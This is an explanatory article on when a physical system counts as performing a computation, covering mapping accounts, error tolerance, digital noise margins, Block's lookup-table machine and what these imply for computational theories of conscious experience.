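# Approximate physical computation and conscious experience

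## What does it mean to say that a physical object computes?

Physical computation is computation by a material thing, such as a calculator, a laptop or, on a widespread view in neuroscience, a brain. Mathematicians define computations exactly, but no machine matches such a definition exactly, because voltages drift, parts wear out and memory is limited. In practice, people say a machine performs a computation when the events inside it come close enough to the mathematical definition. Philosophers have argued since the 1960s about what a good account of this relation would require. Some of these philosophers hold that a physical system has experiences, such as pain or the sight of red, if it performs the right computation. If they are right, the standard for deciding whether a calculator is adding also helps determine which things can have experiences.

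### Abstract and physical computation

In mathematics, a computation is a pattern of states with rules for moving from one to the next. In the 1930s, Alan Turing and Alonzo Church each gave a precise account of what a step-by-step procedure can work out. Turing's account used an imaginary device, now called a Turing machine, that manipulates symbols on a tape by following a finite list of instructions. Mathematicians can prove theorems about this device without building one, and the theorems hold whatever the tape is made of.

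People also use the word "computation" for events in particular objects, such as a calculator on a desk adding 2 and 2. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* separates abstract from concrete computation along these lines, and calls the question of how a physical thing can perform a mathematically defined computation "the problem of computational implementation". Implementation is the relation between a physical system and a computation that it really performs. Real computers do not match the mathematical definitions exactly. Turing's universal machine, which can carry out the instructions of any other Turing machine, has unlimited memory, while every real computer has a finite amount.

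In *Eight questions for computationalists*, a blogger writing as dfranke asks what "the machine computed 2+2" tells us about the machine's physical state before, during and after the computation. The designers of a simple binary electronic calculator might treat any voltage below 0.8 volts as a 0 and any voltage above 2 volts as a 1. Pressing the keys encodes each 2, which is 10 in binary, as a high voltage next to a low one. Then transistors switch, currents flow and the chip warms slightly, all under the ordinary laws of physics. When the voltages settle, three of them are high, low and low. In the last stage, decoding, the designers' rule turns that pattern into 100, which is binary for 4, and the display shows a 4.

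The rule that pairs voltages with 0s and 1s is a mapping that assigns computational states to physical ones. Gamez, in *Computation Theories of Consciousness*, describes the same three stages with a box of stones. Someone can add 10, 4, 18 and 2 by putting those numbers of stones into the box in turn and counting them all at the end. Numbers are involved only when someone counts the stones going in and when someone counts the total, and between those steps there are only stones in a box.

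The same physical change can be interpreted in more than one way. Gamez gives an example in which 24 binary digits in a computer's memory change to a different 24. Dividing the digits into groups of eight and applying the standard character code gives a change from "red" to "sun". Dividing them into groups of six and applying another code gives a change from "ruin" to "raid". Both descriptions fit the voltages. Any claim that a machine performed a particular computation therefore depends on a mapping, even if the mapping is unstated.

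### Automata, functions and algorithms

A finite automaton is about the simplest kind of abstract computation. It has a finite number of states, a finite number of possible inputs, and a rule that gives the next state for every combination of present state and input. A lamp with a push button fits one with two states:

| Present state | Input | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| Off | No press | Off |
| Off | Press | On |
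| On | No press | On |
| On | Press | Off |

The automaton consists only of the table, which contains nothing about bulbs or wires, so a person who turns over a coin at every press would follow it as faithfully as the lamp does. With the labels "even" and "odd" instead of "off" and "on", it tracks whether the number of presses so far is even or odd. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses a still smaller example, an automaton that alternates between 0 and 1 at every step.

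Two further terms matter for the argument about minds. A function is a pairing of inputs with outputs. Addition, for example, pairs 2 and 2 with 4, and 3 and 5 with 8. An algorithm is a series of steps that gets from the input to the output. One calculator might add 2 and 2 in binary, as 10 + 10, working in columns. In the right-hand column, 0 and 0 make 0; in the next, 1 and 1 make 0 with 1 to carry; the carried 1 goes into the left-hand column, giving 100. Another calculator might start at 2 and count up twice, to 3 and then 4. The two machines compute the same function by different algorithms. Their displays would show the same answers, but an engineer with a probe could tell them apart, because only the counting machine has to pass through a state that stands for 3.

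dfranke asked computationalists whether two computations with the same inputs and outputs would feel the same "from the inside", or whether the intermediate steps matter too. The people who replied gave different answers.

### The simple mapping account

The American philosopher Hilary Putnam proposed one of the earliest answers to the implementation problem in the 1960s, and Peter Godfrey-Smith later named it the simple mapping account. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets it out, a physical system performs a computation if it meets two conditions:

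1. There is a mapping from the physical states of the system to the states of the computation.
2. The physical transitions mirror the computational ones. If the computation goes from state s1 to state s2, then a system in a physical state that maps to s1 goes next into a physical state that maps to s2.

The lamp passes if "current flowing" maps to On, "no current" maps to Off, and the button works.

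However, there are more physical states than computational ones. A voltage can be 3.1 volts, 3.11 volts or anything in between, while the calculator's designers want only a 0 and a 1. So a whole group of physical states is usually mapped to one computational state, and some physical states are left out. In the calculator, any voltage above 2 volts counts as a 1, and a voltage of 1.4 volts counts as neither 0 nor 1.

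With the states grouped in this way, the second condition has a compact mathematical form, which *Autonomous Physical Computation* (2026) takes as its definition of implementation. Let F be the physical change that takes the system from one state to the next, G the corresponding step of the abstract computation, and Π the mapping. Then, for every physical state x in the relevant region,

Π(F(x)) = G(Π(x)).

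On the left-hand side, the physical system evolves and someone then reads off the result. On the right, someone reads off the starting state and then works out the abstract step on paper. The system implements the computation if both procedures always give the same result.

The equation rules out some things that people confuse with computing. A footprint is a kind of memory, since it holds information about the foot that made it, but the mud does not then change according to a rule. An observer can also label regions of a system's states with symbols, but the labels alone do not make the system's behaviour follow any table. *Autonomous Physical Computation* adds that, in real equipment, the physical regions must be distinguishable and the physics must carry each region to its proper successor despite noise. The empty band between 0.8 and 2 volts is there so that a small disturbance leaves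 a 1 recognisable as a 1.

The simple mapping account restricts mappings so little that a rock warming in the sun can qualify as an automaton. Most later accounts add restrictions. Some require each physical state to cause the next one. Others impose a counterfactual condition, requiring that the system would also have made the right transitions from states and inputs that never occurred. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), a recent example of the causal approach, compares a causal model of the computation with one of the physical system. It counts the system as implementing the computation if, after a permitted translation between the models' terms, the computational model is a suitable simplification of the physical one.

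### The net-effect definition

All these accounts describe machines that work correctly. Read strictly, the second condition of the simple mapping account fails if a single stray voltage puts the calculator into a wrong state, even if a later circuit corrects the error and the display still shows a 4. Yet hardly anyone who uses calculators would say that this one had failed to add. In practice, people use a looser standard, which can be called the net-effect definition: a system performs a computation when some sequence of physical events in it has a net effect that approximates the computation.

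A slide rule illustrates each part of this definition. To multiply 2 by 2, the user slides one ruler along another and reads a number off the scale. The physical sequence is the movement of the rulers from their starting position to their final one. The printed marks provide the mapping by assigning a number to each length. The target, the mathematically defined function or procedure that the device is supposed to carry out, is multiplication. Because nobody can line up two rulers perfectly, the definition also needs a tolerance, ε, for how far the decoded result may differ from the target result. A reading of 4.01 is within the tolerance if ε is 0.02, but not if ε is 0.005.

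*Novel models of computation from novel physical substrates* (2026) states nearly the same test, following a model of physical computing by Horsman and colleagues. Given a way of representing abstract states physically, a physical system performs an abstract computation if its final state, once decoded, is sufficiently close to the final state of that computation. The representation is essential because without it there is no decoded state to compare with the abstract one.

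The net-effect definition is less strict than the simple mapping account about accuracy, and it can also be less strict about intermediate steps. How much of a machine's inner working has to match depends on the target. If the target is the function of addition, any method that gives the right sum qualifies. If the target is the column method, the comparison also applies to each step, so something in the circuits has to correspond to the carried 1.

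One reply to *Eight questions for computationalists* adopts the loose definition, on which a machine computes 2+2 if it accepts two numbers and almost always gives their sum, by any method, including looking the answer up in a list. The same reply denies that a machine which always outputs 4 computes 2+2. That seems right, but a definition that considers only one run can't exclude this machine, because its output is correct when someone enters 2 and 2. The definition has to require a match across a range of inputs. *When does a control system compute?* (2026) includes this requirement at an earlier stage, when investigators are still finding out how a device behaves. They need close agreement between theory and device for enough different starting states to trust the theory. Only then can they use the device to find the result of a computation they have not done themselves.

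### Experience and computationalism

Experience is what it is like for a subject to be in a state, such as how a burn feels or how a ripe tomato looks. Some writers call these felt qualities "qualia". They seem to differ from what the philosopher Ned Block called access consciousness, the availability of information for speech, reasoning and the control of behaviour. When someone burns a hand, information about the burn is available for reporting it and moving the hand away, and the person also feels pain.

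Computationalism, as used here, is the view that implementing the right computation is enough for having experience. *Two flavors of computational functionalism* describes a stronger version, on which a thing is conscious if and only if it implements a particular kind of program, and the program fully encodes what the experience is like. Either version leads to substrate independence, the claim that the same experience can occur in different materials if the right organisation is present. Gamez concludes that if consciousness depends on a computation, it makes no difference whether that computation runs as voltages in a modern computer, on the cogs of Babbage's Analytical Engine, or by hand.

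The philosopher Nick Bostrom relied on a more cautious version in the argument that we may be living in a computer simulation. *We are not living in a simulation*, dfranke's attack on that argument, quotes the passage in full. Bostrom assumed only that a program would have experiences if it reproduced the structure of a brain's computational processes in fine enough detail, for instance down to individual synapses, the junctions between nerve cells. He did not assume that behaving like a person would be enough. Smaller things, such as the chemicals that carry signals across a synapse, would matter to experience only through their influence on the computation. In terms of the net-effect definition, Bostrom's target was synaptic activity, and anything finer could differ as long as that activity came out the same.

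Computationalism about experience is easily confused with claims that are much easier to defend. Many cognitive scientists hold that computation explains thinking, such as how people parse a sentence or plan a route. A theory could explain all of that and leave open why toothache hurts. The usual labels don't distinguish these claims clearly. *Computational functionalism probably can't explain phenomenal consciousness* lists several published definitions of the view it argues against, including the slogan that the mind is the software of the brain. That slogan is about the mind as a whole, and experience may be only one part of the mind.

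Saying that scientists can model a brain on a computer is also different from saying that the brain itself computes. Scientists model rivers and planets too, without concluding that rivers compute. Shagrir (2022), in *The Nature of Physical Computation*, observes that the two claims are easier to confuse in neuroscience than in astrophysics. For example, in a 2006 introduction to a special issue of *Science*, Stern and Travis wrote about using computer simulations to study the nervous system, and immediately afterwards about the computations that single neurons perform. dfranke's position shows how different the claims can be, since it allows that a machine could correctly answer every question about what a person was feeling and still have none of those feelings.

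Computationalists about experience need more than a good model. They need the brain, and any machine that is to share its experiences, to perform the relevant computation, so they must define what performing a computation is. The net-effect definition grew out of judging whether a machine is useful, and it works well for that purpose. An engineer can pick a mapping that is easy to read and a tolerance that suits the job. A slide rule that is accurate enough for building a bridge may be too inaccurate for navigation. Gamez concludes that computing is a use that people make of objects. The solar system becomes a computer when someone reads the date of a planetary alignment off it, even though this doesn't change how the planets move. Gamez writes, "My consciousness does not appear when someone uses my brain as a computer."

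A computationalist can reply that brains compute whether or not anyone uses their computations. But the net-effect definition still includes a tolerance for error, and people have always set tolerances according to what a machine is for. The buyer of a calculator can decide how much error to accept, but whether a machine feels pain does not seem to be something its buyer can decide.

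## How closely must a physical process match a computation?

In the net-effect definition, ε limits how far a machine's decoded result may differ from the target result. Applying that limit requires a procedure for finding and comparing the two results. Horsman, Stepney and colleagues (2014) based their procedure in *When does a physical system compute?* on experimental physics, where researchers work out what a theory predicts and compare it with what happened.

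### Comparing two results

Suppose an engineer builds an analog circuit to add voltages, with each volt standing for 1. To find out whether it adds 1 and 2, the engineer goes through four steps:

1. Represent the starting state. The input wires carry 1 volt and 2 volts, which the mapping turns into the numbers 1 and 2.
2. Work out the abstract result. The rule for addition gives 3.
3. Let the circuit run. Currents flow, and the output wire settles at 3.02 volts.
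4. Represent the final state. The same mapping turns the output voltage into the number 3.02.

With F for the physical change, G for the abstract step and Π for the mapping, as in the simple mapping account, the test is

|Π(F(x)) − G(Π(x))| < ε.

The simple mapping account requires the two results to be equal. Here they differ by 0.02, so the circuit fails that requirement. If the results may differ by up to ε, the circuit passes when ε is 0.05 and fails when ε is 0.01. In mathematics, a diagram "commutes" when two routes through it lead to the same place. Later papers in this tradition call a diagram "ε-commuting" if the physical and abstract routes end within ε of each other.

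Physicists choose ε according to their purpose. Horsman and colleagues contrast an undergraduate measuring a well-studied device for an assignment with a team that needs much closer agreement because it is testing whether it has found the Higgs boson.

A gap larger than ε shows that something is wrong but doesn't identify the fault. In 2011, physicists at the OPERA experiment reported neutrinos travelling faster than light. A wrongly connected cable had given the detections incorrect times, so the fault was in the fourth step, the translation from detector to numbers, and not in the theory of relativity. When the equipment is sound, physicists who find a large gap revise their theory, while engineers usually rebuild the device.

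One can also revise the computation to fit the physical process. *Novel models of computation from novel physical substrates* discusses hardware that sends photons through a network of beam splitters and loses some on the way. The paper starts from a model without losses, adds two models of loss, and presents a programming language for the lossy hardware. Losses no longer count as errors once the computation includes them, so a machine that performs the lossless computation badly may still perform a lossy one well.

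*When does a control system compute?* states the test with a general distance function instead of subtraction, and calls ε "problem-dependent". The choice of distance function matters as much as the choice of ε. If a calculator should show 4 but shows 3, the answer is off by one, but all three binary digits are wrong (011 instead of 100). If it shows 0, the answer is off by four, but only one binary digit is wrong. Someone adding up a bill would prefer the 3, while an engineer looking for a faulty wire would probably count the wrong digits.

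### The L-machine

Ladyman, Presnell and colleagues (2007), in *The connection between logical and thermodynamic irreversibility*, used a definition with no ε at all. They were defending Landauer's principle, according to which erasing information gives off heat, and they needed to say precisely when a device carries out a logical operation, L. They called such a device an L-machine. In an early draft of the paper, Short, Ladyman and colleagues (2005), in *The Connection between Logical and Thermodynamical Irreversibility*, build the definition from four parts: a device, a physical input state D_in(x) for every logical input x, a physical output state D_out(y) for every logical output y, and a physical evolution Λ. The device is an L-machine if, for every input x,

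Λ(D_in(x)) = D_out(L(x)).

The operation AND gives 1 only when both of its inputs are 1. It has four possible pairs of inputs, so an AND-machine needs four physical processes, one for each pair. A device that gets three pairs right and the fourth wrong is not an AND-machine. One successful process is not enough either because, as Short and colleagues point out, anyone could pick an arbitrary physical process and stipulate that its initial state represents the input and its final state the output.

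Exact agreement doesn't require the electrons to follow the same paths every time, because the states in the definition are macroscopic and each covers a huge number of microscopic arrangements. Still, the device must always end in the right macroscopic state, and real devices sometimes fail. Horsman and colleagues object that scientists in practice accept much looser agreement. This is a fair objection to using the L-machine as a test for real computers. But Ladyman's group wanted to prove a theorem about every device that carries out a given operation, and an idealised device is a reasonable starting point for such a proof.

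Exact definitions remain in use. *Autonomous Physical Computation* allows one system to satisfy its equation at several levels of description, from a detailed physical readout to a coarse account of the task. The main definition in Dehghani and Caterina's *Physical Computing* (2023) is stricter, requiring that decoding a physical state and encoding the result again give back the original state. Taken literally, this rules out an ordinary calculator, because a wire at 3.1 volts decodes to 1, but encoding a 1 might produce 3.3 volts. Dehghani and Caterina say that a weaker relation between encoding and decoding could replace the exact one.

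Rescorla's *A theory of computational implementation* requires instead that the system "reliably transit" between computational states as the model's instructions specify. Reliability concerns how often a machine makes errors, whereas ε concerns how large they are. A slide rule is slightly wrong nearly every time. A laptop is hardly ever wrong, but a single wrong digit can change its answer enormously. A standard for approximation therefore needs to limit both the frequency and the size of errors.

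### The further conditions

A small gap between the two results is only part of what Horsman and colleagues require. They list four conditions for using a physical system as a computer:

- People have a theory of the device that they have tested in relevant situations and trust.
- The mapping works in both directions, so that a user can encode the input as well as decode the output.
- The device has at least one basic operation that takes inputs to outputs, such as a logic gate.
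- The theory, the mapping and the operations together pass the comparison.

They also require a "computational entity" that does the encoding and decoding, which need not be human or conscious. Finally, the device has to predict the result of the computation, so nobody may choose the mapping after seeing how the physical process ended. They describe people who start a process in some new material, measure it at the beginning and the end, and then look for a computation that connects the two measurements. A stone can "evaluate" the gravitational constant this way, but only for someone who already knows it.

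These conditions make the account stricter than the net-effect definition, which requires only that the result be close enough. For example, a soap film sometimes settles into the shortest network of lines that connects a set of points, but it can also settle into a longer network and stay there. When a film happens to find the shortest one, its decoded result is correct. By the standard of Horsman's group, it has not computed the answer, because nobody had good grounds to expect that this film would get it right.

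Researchers used an evolutionary search to configure a liquid crystal display as a computing device. Users could rely on it within the range they had tested, but because nobody knew how it produced its results, they had no basis for trusting a bigger display or a new kind of input. Horsman (2018), in *Abstraction/Representation Theory for Heterotic Physical Computing*, distinguishes valid theories from good ones. A theory is valid if it has passed in every situation tested so far, and good if people can also be confident about situations they have not tested. Encoding a new problem in a device requires a theory that is both.

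When a physical process differs too much from the computation, Horsman's group does not call it computing. Redesigning the device in response is engineering, and changing the theory is an experiment.

Dehghani and Caterina doubt that these conditions are enough. They warn that the account restricts the mapping so little that it could inherit the weakness of the simple mapping account, and they ask whether it can represent what the system would have done in other circumstances. The ban on choosing the mapping afterwards partly addresses these concerns, since a mapping fixed in advance has to work for inputs that nobody has tried yet. However, this response relies on what users can justifiably expect, which suits decisions about whether to rely on a device better than it suits a theory of experience. People presumably felt pain long before anyone had a tested theory of the brain.

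### Why errors accumulate in analog machines

Most computations take many steps, and matching each step within ε does not guarantee a match at the end. MIT OpenCourseWare's *The Digital Abstraction* (2017) illustrates the problem with a black-and-white picture, in which 0 volts stands for black, 1 volt for white and voltages in between for greys. One kind of circuit block copies its input voltage, and another inverts it, turning white into black. A chain with an even number of inverting blocks should return the original picture, but it comes out slightly blurred because no block follows its mathematical description exactly.

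The final error depends on how the small errors combine. If each of 100 copying blocks adds 0.001 volts, the last voltage is off by 0.1 volts, a tenth of the range from black to white. If the errors are random and independent, with as many too high as too low, they partly cancel, and the typical total is about 0.01 volts. Other operations make errors grow faster. If a calculation doubles its number at every step, an initial error of 0.001 will exceed 1 after ten steps.

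A later block can't correct an error from an earlier one. If a patch of the picture should be at 0.5 volts and arrives at 0.501, nothing in the signal marks it as wrong, because 0.501 volts is the correct value for a slightly lighter patch. A circuit that pushed every 0.501 back to 0.5 would also erase real differences between greys. Analog machines have no general way to restore a signal, because every voltage in the range is a valid value. Horsman and colleagues note that anyone who chains steps that match only within ε has to track how the errors spread.

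Analog precision also has a practical limit. According to MIT OpenCourseWare, measuring a voltage to a millionth of a volt is quite challenging, and measuring it to a billionth is probably nearly impossible, partly because of thermal noise. Dividing 1 volt into millionths gives about a million distinguishable values. A digital machine can represent as many values with 20 wires, each of which only has to be high or low, and about a trillion with 40. Digital designers can therefore increase precision by adding parts of ordinary quality instead of finding better ones, as analog designers must.

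An analog device can still compute on the ε version of the definition. *When does a control system compute?* explicitly allows continuous and mechanical devices if they are accurate enough for the computations their user needs. For example, it concludes that a steam engine's centrifugal governor computes. The governor uses a pair of spinning balls to regulate the engine's steam supply.

### How digital circuits remove small errors

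Digital circuits avoid the problem by ignoring most differences in voltage. The calculator, for example, treats anything below 0.8 volts as a 0 and anything above 2 volts as a 1. University of Washington's *What is digital hardware?* gives the same thresholds. Engineers call the gap between them the forbidden zone. A circuit may treat a voltage in this zone as a 0 or a 1, and not necessarily the same way each time. Without the gap, the circuit would have to measure voltages near the dividing line very accurately, which is slow and expensive.

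The two bands are not enough by themselves. A gate could send out a 0 at 0.79 volts, and 0.02 volts of electrical noise would push it into the forbidden zone before it reached the next gate. Designers therefore set stricter limits for the voltages that a gate sends out than for those it accepts. MIT OpenCourseWare works through an example for an inverter, a gate that turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0:

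| | As an output | As an input |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as 0 | 0.5 volts or less | 1 volt or less |
| Counts as 1 | 3.5 volts or more | 3 volts or more |

The difference of 0.5 volts in each row is the noise margin. Suppose one inverter outputs a 0 at 0.5 volts and noise raises it to 0.9. That is still below 1 volt, so the second inverter outputs a 1 at 3.5 volts or more. If noise then lowers this to 3.1 volts, the third inverter still receives a valid 1 and outputs 0.5 volts or less. After two disturbances of 0.4 volts, the signal is as clean as when it started. In a chain of analog blocks, both disturbances could have remained at the end.

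The gate can do this because its output responds nonlinearly to its input. Within the valid bands, small changes in the input hardly affect the output, and this low gain restores weak signals, according to course notes from UMBC, a university in Maryland. Between the bands, the output swings steeply from one level to the other. MIT OpenCourseWare shows that noise margins require a steep stretch, and that resistors, capacitors and inductors alone cannot supply it. Digital circuits therefore need parts that can amplify, such as transistors.

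Restoration moves all the tolerance into the width of the voltage bands. Two runs of the same addition will involve slightly different voltages, perhaps 3.6 volts on a wire in one and 3.7 in the other. The mapping turns both into a 1, so the decoded results are identical, and the difference between the physical result and the abstract one is exactly zero. As long as the noise stays within the margins, an ordinary computer chip satisfies the strict equation of the L-machine, with each band serving as one of its physical states.

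### The errors that remain

Noise sometimes exceeds the margins, and parts sometimes fail. Even a tiny chance of error at each step can matter, because computers take so many steps. Suppose a machine has a one-in-a-billion chance of error at each step, independent of errors at other steps. The chance that a run of n steps contains no errors is (1 − 10⁻⁹)ⁿ. For a billion steps this is about 0.37, so the run will probably contain at least one error. For 100 million steps it is about 0.90, and for 10 billion it is less than one in 20,000. To have a 99 per cent chance of completing a billion steps without error, the machine needs an error rate of about one in 100 billion per step.

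How much an error matters depends on where it happens. In a 30-digit binary number, a mistake in the last digit changes the value by 1, while a mistake in the first changes it by more than 500 million. A machine may also discard the wrong digit before using it, so that the error doesn't affect the final result. Such an error matters only if the machine has to match the steps of an algorithm as well as the function.

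Designers can make errors rarer by using spare parts. The mathematician John von Neumann analysed ways of getting reliable results from unreliable components in 1956. In a simple version, three copies of a part do the same job, each giving a 0 or a 1, and a voting circuit passes on whichever answer the majority gives. If each part fails independently with probability q, the vote goes wrong in two cases:

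- Exactly two parts fail, with probability 3q²(1 − q).
- All three fail, with probability q³.

These add up to 3q² − 2q³. For q = 0.01, the total is about 0.0003, less than a thirtieth of the error probability of a single part. At the earlier error rate of one in a billion per step, a perfect voting circuit reduces the chance of any wrong result in a billion steps from about 63 per cent to about three in a billion.

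Real voting circuits are not perfect. If the voter gives the wrong answer 1 per cent of the time, the whole arrangement fails slightly more often than a single part would. The voter has to be more reliable than the parts it checks, or designers have to build spare voters too. Voting also can't correct a mistake that all the copies share. Horsman and colleagues mention the well-known flaw in the arithmetic unit of Intel's Pentium processor, and three Pentiums with that flaw would all have given the same wrong answer.

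### What sets the tolerance?

In all these cases people chose the tolerance to suit a purpose. In *We are not living in a simulation*, dfranke lets an ordinary PC stand in for a Turing machine as long as nobody asks for more decimal places than fit in its memory, so the required accuracy depends on the question. Even digital thresholds are chosen, within limits set by the gate's physical behaviour. In MIT's example, the designer could have required an input of more than 3 volts for a 1, but chose a lower figure to leave a wide noise margin.

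A computationalist about experience can't rely on this kind of choice and needs another way to determine what counts as close enough. One option is to set ε to zero and require an exact match. If physical states are described finely, probably no brain or computer would ever meet that standard. Broader states, as in the L-machine, make a match possible, but then someone has to say how broad the states may be, which raises the problem of tolerance again, this time for the mapping. An exact standard also has to specify a period, because a system required to make every transition correctly throughout its life would be disqualified by one chance error.

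The system's own physical behaviour is a better basis for grouping its physical states into computational ones. In a digital circuit, the gates push voltages towards two levels and away from the region between them, whether or not anybody is watching. This gives a reason to group the voltages into 0s and 1s that doesn't depend on a user. If brains restore their signals in a similar way, a computationalist could argue that brains have natural computational states too. But even the steep part of a gate's response is a continuous curve, with no point at which a 0 physically stops being a 0. And although restoration can indicate what the states are, it doesn't determine what error rate is acceptable.

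Biological function might determine the tolerable error rate. Natural selection favoured brains that worked well enough for their owners to survive, so one could set the tolerance at the accuracy that survival required. This would give brains a standard that no engineer chose, but it is much less clear what standard it would give a computer, whose functions come from the people who built it. There is also no obvious reason why feeling a burn should require the same accuracy as pulling a hand away from a fire.

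The remaining possibility is to use no cut-off. Anderson (2008), in *An information-theoretic measure for the computational fidelity of physical processes*, proposes a measure of how closely a physical process mirrors a logic operation. An engineer can use such a measure to rank two imperfect gates without deciding whether either passes or fails. A computationalist who applied it to minds would also need a rule connecting the degree of match to experience. Anderson's measure concerns logic operations in hardware and does not supply such a rule.

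## If only the result counts, would a lookup table have the experience too?

The net-effect definition limits how far a machine's result may be off, but not how the machine reaches it. So if the target is a function, such as addition, a machine that looks up stored answers performs the same computation as one that works them out.

At least one commercial computer, a small scientific machine called the IBM 1620, added, subtracted and multiplied by consulting tables in its memory, according to its manual (IBM, 1965). Columbia University Computing History reports that it was nicknamed CADET, for "Can't Add Doesn't Even Try". Looking up answers was enough to give users correct sums, but it is less obvious that it would be enough to produce conscious experience.

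### Block's lookup-table machine

Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), imagined a machine that looks up its side of a conversation. Block was attacking a definition of intelligence based on the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. On this definition, anything that can reply sensibly to whatever the judge types is intelligent. The machine works as follows:

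1. A team lists every series of sentences that people could type in an hour, and keeps those in which one party's replies make sense. To give the machine a definite personality, the team might choose replies that Block's Aunt Bertha would give.
2. The judge types a sentence, A. The machine finds the stored conversations that start with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B.
3. The judge types C. The machine finds the conversations that start with A, B and C, picks one and types its fourth sentence. It continues like this until the hour is up.

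The machine would pass the test, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster". The team thought of all its clever remarks in advance. Block adds that the machine would be just as unintelligent if a cosmic accident had produced its table, because its own processing would still be extremely simple.

The calculator that always shows 4 fails the requirement of correct outputs across a range of inputs, but Block's machine meets it, because it has a suitable reply for every conversation that could take place. Block also argues that rounding all sensory input finely enough would make no mental or behavioural difference. After rounding, only a finite number of stimulus sequences are possible in a given time, so a table could control a robot as well as answer typed messages.

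The table would be enormous. Block arbitrarily supposes that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful 20-word sentences and that an hour's conversation contains 100 of them, which gives (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰, or 10¹⁵⁰⁰, possible conversations. The team can shrink the table by storing only one reply to each thing the judge might say. Only the judge's 50 sentences then vary, but the table still has about 10⁷⁵⁰ entries. Even six sentences from the judge allow 10⁹⁰ combinations, more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, allowed messages of up to 500 characters and calculated more than 10¹⁷⁰⁰⁰ entries for an hour.

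Block replies that a definition of intelligence has to give the right verdict on any logically possible machine, even one nobody could build. This is a good reply to someone offering a definition, but a computationalist who thinks that a law of nature connects computation with experience can fairly ask what an impossible machine proves. Small lookup tables are possible, though, as the 1620 shows, and an engineer could in principle replace small parts of a brain with them. So the computationalist still has to say whether looking up an answer counts as computing it.

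### Functions or algorithms?

Block's argument was about thought, and experience is a separate question. In 2011, about fifteen readers of the web forum LessWrong answered the question about functions and algorithms in *Eight questions for computationalists*. Seven chose algorithms, three leaned towards functions, and the rest were undecided or rejected the question.

Two of the seven gave lookup tables as their reason. One of them thought a giant table would not be conscious, although the process that produced it could be. Another respondent compared someone who has an emotion with a psychopath who imitates it perfectly. A respondent on the other side argued that a report of how an algorithm feels from the inside is part of its output, and so part of the function. Block's machine makes this hard to accept, because its reports of pain could match Aunt Bertha's word for word.

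*The conscious tape* poses a dilemma. If experience is something that a computation produces, only the output matters, so a motionless tape with that output written on it would be conscious. If experience is the computing itself, the steps matter, but the post objects that a computational analysis never treats one method as producing something extra that another method does not.

That objection is too strong, because computer scientists distinguish between algorithms for the same function, such as adding in columns and counting up. Block, in *The Mind as the Software of the Brain*, likewise treats binary and decimal multiplication as different computations. A computationalist can therefore say that experience depends on the algorithm without appealing to anything outside computation.

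McDermott challenges the distinction between looking up an answer and working it out. Suppose a program accurately models Aunt Bertha's mind. Programmers often make code faster by "unrolling" a loop, which means writing out its repetitions one after another. McDermott proves that if the conversation has a time limit, a series of such changes can turn the Aunt Bertha program into a table like Block's, with each change preserving the program's meaning. He asks which change would make the program stop being intelligent.

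The lack of an obvious stopping point between the program and the table doesn't show that the two are alike. Taking grains from a heap one at a time eventually leaves no heap, even if no single grain makes the difference. Something also had to produce the replies in the table. If a computer fills it in from the Aunt Bertha program, it has to compute her reaction in every possible conversation before the test. If running the program is enough for experience, the experiences might occur while the table is being filled in, and none might occur during the test. McDermott's argument is compatible with this, since it allows that even the original program might lack experience.

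### One adder built in two ways

If the algorithm matters, how finely does it have to be described? A full adder is a circuit that adds three binary digits, one from each of two numbers and a carry from the previous column, and outputs a sum digit and a new carry. *Intermediate States* compares two full adders that always give the same answers. One has five gates: two AND, two XOR (which give 1 if their two inputs differ), and one OR (which gives 1 if at least one input is 1). The other has nine NOR gates, which give 1 only if both inputs are 0.

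Suppose all three inputs are 0 and A changes to 1. The correct output is a sum of 1 and a carry of 0.

| What one compares | Five-gate adder | Nine-gate adder |
|---|---|---|
| Final output | Sum 1, carry 0 | Sum 1, carry 0 |
| Comparing A with B | A gate gives 1 if they differ | A gate gives 1 if they are the same |
| Checking whether A and B are both 1 | One gate does this | No gate does this |
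| Carry output on the way | Stays at 0 | Briefly goes to 1 |

In the nine-gate adder, a change at the first gate reaches the carry output before another change that should cancel it. The carry is therefore 1 from the fourth to the seventh tick of the simulation, and the sum becomes correct on the eighth. Designers ignore this because the computer reads the outputs only after they have settled.

The two adders compute the same function but differ in their gates, though a mapping that swapped 0 and 1 on one wire would remove the difference in the table's second row. If the algorithm matters, do these differences matter too? A computationalist might say that they are too small, and that only the column method, with its digits and carries, counts. In that case the whole adder is a single step, and only its net effect matters.

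A computationalist who says that the gates matter faces the same problem about what is inside each gate. An engineer specifies an XOR gate entirely by its outputs for the four possible pairs of inputs, and can build one from five NOR gates or a four-line lookup table. Block calls parts like this primitive processors, and says they are "the only computational devices for which behaviorism is true", meaning that two of them are equivalent if they respond alike. He describes an AND gate made of switches and an electromagnet, and another made of a cat, some mice and some cheese. But if someone used a whole computer as a gate, Block says the real primitives would be the gates inside that computer.

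A process can therefore involve both calculation and lookup. Someone who uses a table of single-digit sums to add two long numbers, column by column, follows an algorithm for the whole sum and looks up the answer at every step. One of the LessWrong respondents who chose algorithms conceded that "at some point you get to steps where it's just functions".

### A program inside a program

A laptop can run an emulator, a program that reproduces the behaviour of an old home computer such as the Commodore 64, and the emulated Commodore can run a game. Mallah's *Structure and Dynamics in Implementation of Computations* states a simulation principle for such cases: if a physical system implements one computation, and that computation implements another, the physical system implements both. The computation in the middle is a virtual machine. Here the laptop implements the emulator, and the emulator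 implements the Commodore, so the laptop also implements the Commodore.

With exact matching, the principle follows from the equation for implementation. Let F be the change in the laptop, G₁ the corresponding step of the emulator and G₂ the corresponding step of the Commodore. The mapping Π₁ goes from the laptop to the emulator, and Π₂ from the emulator to the Commodore. Then

Π₂(Π₁(F(x))) = Π₂(G₁(Π₁(x))) = G₂(Π₂(Π₁(x))).

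Applying both mappings in turn gives a single mapping from the laptop to the Commodore, and it passes the test.

The principle can fail when matches only have to hold within a tolerance. Suppose the laptop matches the emulator within ε₁, the emulator matches the Commodore within ε₂, and Π₂ can enlarge differences up to K times. The combined error can then be as large as Kε₁ + ε₂. If both tolerances are 0.01 and K is 10, the combined error can reach 0.11, even though each match is within 0.01. Digital machines avoid this problem as long as their circuits keep restoring the signal.

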